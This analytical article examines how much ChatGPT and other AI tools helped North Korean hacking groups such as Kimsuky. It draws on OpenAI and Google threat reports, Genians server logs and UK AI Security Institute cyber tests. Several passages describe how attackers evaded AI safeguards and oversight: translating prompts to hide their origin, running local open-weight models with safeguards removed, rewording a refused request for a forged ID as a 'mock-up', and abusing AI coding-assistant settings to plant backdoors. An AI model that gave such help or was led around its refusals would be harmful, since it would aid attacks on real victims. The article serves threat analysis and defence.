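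At least one news article reversed OpenAI's finding. In a copy saved in December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reports OpenAI as saying that the hackers gained "novel capabilities" from its models, beyond what public sources offered. The writer or an editor probably dropped a negative, because the same sentence then describes only "incremental efficiency". The site may have corrected the live page since. OpenAI used the phrase "incremental efficiency" for the Chinese-language accounts, not in its case study on the Korean-language ones.

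The claim of consistent refusals also needs care because it comes from the summary of OpenAI's full report, which covers all the hacking cases together. The Russian-language case study mentions refused requests for exploits and keyloggers, but the Korean-language one gives no examples of refusals.

### Three kinds of uplift

Uplift is the difference that access to an AI model makes to what an attacker can do. A model might provide an ability that attackers could not get elsewhere, such as a way to exploit a flaw nobody else has found. It might also let a beginner do what used to take an expert, or let the same people work faster and attack more targets.

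OpenAI's finding covers only new abilities, not time saved. Without ChatGPT, a hypothetical programmer on the team might need two working days of reading documentation and old forum posts to fix a crashing script that copies browser cookies. With ChatGPT, the repair might take two hours. The finished script would be the same, and everything ChatGPT explained would already be on the internet, so OpenAI could truthfully report no novel capabilities even though the programmer had saved 14 hours. A team with ten such problems a month would save 140 hours, most of one person's working month.

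The finding doesn't rule out that ChatGPT helped beginners, either. Public write-ups explain reflective DLL loading, for instance, but someone new to Windows programming may not be able to follow them. If ChatGPT answered that person's questions until the code worked, they would gain an ability they didn't have before, even though it wasn't "beyond what is already publicly available".

### Reasons to think the help was small

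Many of the operators' requests were for ordinary programming help, and the attack methods they asked about were already known. If they were the embassy attackers, they also had years of experience. Genians traces Kimsuky's use of GitHub-style repositories to a campaign disclosed in 2023, and the group was spear phishing long before ChatGPT existed.

Advice from a model also helps only if the user follows it. The Chinese-language operators in the same report discussed with ChatGPT the details of encrypting C2 traffic, then protected their own with a simple fixed key. OpenAI took this as a sign that they were technically competent but unsophisticated.

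If the operators were North Korean, ChatGPT's help with phishing emails may have been valuable even though they already wrote Korean. A notice from a South Korean tax office would look odd to its recipient if it used northern spelling, and ChatGPT could have changed it to standard South Korean spelling. OpenAI does not say whether the operators used ChatGPT this way.

### What OpenAI could not see

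OpenAI generally cannot tell what people do with ChatGPT's answers. The Korean-language operators may have abandoned half the scripts or used all of them against real victims. To measure how much ChatGPT helped, OpenAI would also have to know how well the operators would have done without it, which the chat logs can't show.

OpenAI was also judging its own product. The company would have been embarrassed to find that ChatGPT had greatly helped North Korean hackers, and outsiders cannot check the transcripts. This is not a reason to think OpenAI's conclusion is false. Google similarly reported in the February 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers achieve breakthrough capabilities with AI. But much of its evidence came from its own model, Gemini, so it had a similar interest in the answer.

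A case from April 2026 illustrates why "no novel capabilities" is a poor measure of harm. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026), a study for the security firm Expel, describes a different North Korean group that sends software developers fake job offers and coding tests containing hidden malware. The group used generative AI heavily, including ChatGPT and the AI code editor Cursor. It took data on 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 infected systems. In the first three months of 2026, the wallets it collected held up to $12 million, but hardware security devices protected many of them, and Hutchins could not tell how much the group stole.

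OpenAI told Expel that a small number of accounts had made limited use of ChatGPT for dual-use requests, and that it had not identified any novel capabilities. That may well be true. Much of the group's malware had been around for some time, so AI does not account for everything the group stole. But two newer tools were written entirely by AI, which Hutchins confirmed from prompts the hackers accidentally leaked.

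In the same study, the job-offer group was a partial exception to Hutchins's earlier argument that AI was unlikely to help less skilled people much in writing useful malware. He had reasoned that models reproduce common patterns, and security software is best at catching common malware. But the group mostly attacked individuals, whose computers often have no such software. Even on a few company machines with leading security products, its malware did not immediately set off alerts, perhaps because it used programming languages that are unusual for malware but normal on a developer's computer.

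### Logs from Kimsuky-linked servers

The most detailed evidence on Kimsuky itself comes from Genians, which spent months tracking the group's C2 servers and analysing their logs. The attackers also used these servers to develop malware and study AI. Some of the logs contain keystrokes, copied text and window titles, perhaps because the attackers tested their spyware on themselves.

In one sequence, someone typed a question in Korean about how to disable the Report feature in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, and put it through Google Translate. Genians repeated the translation and got the same English text that appears in the clipboard log. The next keystrokes were "paste" and "enter", in a browser window titled "ChatGPT".

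In a longer query, the writer asked for some material to be checked for wallet passwords, Gmail logins and website registrations, requesting a detailed analysis and pleading for it not to be careless. This reads like a request to sort through stolen data, but Genians found no record that anyone sent it to an AI service. The query is more useful as evidence of who wrote it, because it spells the Korean word for "exposure" as 로출 (*rochul*), as North Koreans do, where South Koreans write 노출 (*nochul*). The writer repeatedly used the backspace key to make corrections but kept this and similar spellings, so they were probably habits rather than typing errors.

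Genians also found traces of three programs for running AI models on one's own computer: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Ollama had created the key files it makes when first started, so the attackers had run it. GPT4All had a database from its feature for answering questions about the user's own documents. Genians suggests that attackers could use the feature to find valuable information in stolen files, though it does not identify the documents involved. The attackers had also collected speech-recognition software and code libraries for adding AI to their own programs.

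But the attackers had also saved beginner tutorials in Korean, including one on machine learning. People who already had a working AI system for searching stolen files would probably not need them. Genians similarly concluded that the attackers were learning how to fit existing models into their tools. It found no training datasets or customised models to suggest they were training their own.

Kimsuky seems to have started using AI for its lures sooner. The group used to recycle stolen documents as decoys, but in 2026 Genians repeatedly saw decoys that appeared to be AI-written. Several had the uniform layout of an AI document generator, and some had emoji in the headings of investment material. Two files listed python-docx, a programming library for making Word documents, as their author. That proves only that a program assembled the files, although chatbots often use the same library. The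 logs are firmer evidence because they show the attackers editing a document in Cursor and then opening the resulting PDF to review it.

Kimsuky's break-in methods hardly changed. The group still sent emails with disguised shortcuts that started PowerShell scripts, as it had for years. AI may have made the preparation quicker and the documents more polished, but a security product that watches for suspicious scripts would be just as likely to catch the attack.

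### The same file names as in the embassy campaign

The scripts Genians describes share some odd details with those from the embassy campaign, though Genians does not compare the two. In both, the malware saved information about a victim's computer in files named after its IP address and the time, followed by either "XXX-kkk.txt" or "0956_info.txt". Trellix and Genians both describe the same seven-byte repair to a download disguised as a text document.

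Many attackers put the date in a file name, but two unrelated teams would be very unlikely to choose "XXX-kkk" and "0956_info" independently. Someone could have copied the names from Trellix's report after August 2025, though they would have had little to gain. It is more likely that the same developers, or people who shared their code, were behind both sets of attacks.

None of this ties the logs to the banned ChatGPT accounts. Genians published no account name or other detail that matches OpenAI's case study. The banned users also wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Korean, while the person in the logs translated a question into English first. They could be different people, or one team that changed its habits.

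### What translation and local models hide

Genians thinks the person in the logs may have translated the question to get a better answer or to draw on English-language technical material. Translating it also removed evidence, because the use of Korean was one of the few things that OpenAI publicly cited as consistent with North Korean hackers. If the banned users had translated everything first, OpenAI would have seen English questions with no North Korean spelling, and the original Korean would have gone to Google. OpenAI would still have had the hours of activity, the network addresses and the pattern of requests.

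Attackers can hide far more by running a model on their own computers. No outside company receives the prompts, so none can notice a pattern, ban the user or pass indicators to partners. Many such models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and modify them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them.

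Attackers who want this privacy have to use weaker models, but the gap is small. The institute estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on the institute's tests as closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026. Those closed models all came out after OpenAI's October report, so the banned accounts could only have used older ones. But the best open-weight models need much more memory than an ordinary PC has, so someone with a cheap rented server would have to use a smaller one.

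### Other evidence from North Korea

Kimsuky was probably using AI for lures by July 2025, around the time OpenAI may have been investigating the banned accounts. The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* describes an email to a South Korean military-related organisation that included a forged military ID card. Genians presumed the image was AI-generated. Chatbots normally refuse to copy such cards, but the hackers apparently got around this by asking for a mock-up or sample design. A competent graphic designer could have made the same card, so AI substituted for an existing skill here.

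The Gmail-stealing browser extension that Enki White Hat analysed is a similar case, because Kimsuky had stolen email before. Hutchins says emoji in such code are a useful clue that AI wrote it, because they are so awkward to type on a desktop computer that few programmers would bother.

Other North Korean groups use AI for research. Google says UNC2970, which often poses as a corporate recruiter, used Gemini to look up technical jobs and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies. A careful person with a search engine could have found the same information, but more slowly.

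The clearest example of AI helping attackers do more work comes from Google's May 2026 report. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test code that exploits them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". OpenAI describes nothing comparable in its account of the Korean-language operators.

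Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published in October, found that North Korean hackers were expanding their use of AI to varying degrees. In November, Google described a suspected North Korean group that attacked cryptocurrency companies partly by abusing AI coding assistants, according to Reddy's *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (2026). EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) reports that the group altered developer settings to install a backdoor through the victims' own AI tools.

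### Models have improved since 2025

OpenAI's finding concerns the models that the operators could use in 2025, and newer ones can do much more. In tests by the AI Security Institute in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

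In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from a harder test, called Zero Energy. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. The model had no human help. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

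The conditions favoured the model because no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards against hacking that users of the public version would face. Those safeguards may work better against a request to break into a whole network than against the dual-use questions in the October case, because such a request is harder to pass off as ordinary programming. But an attacker who got around them could have the model carry out most of an intrusion, which is far more help than OpenAI reported ChatGPT giving the Korean-language operators.
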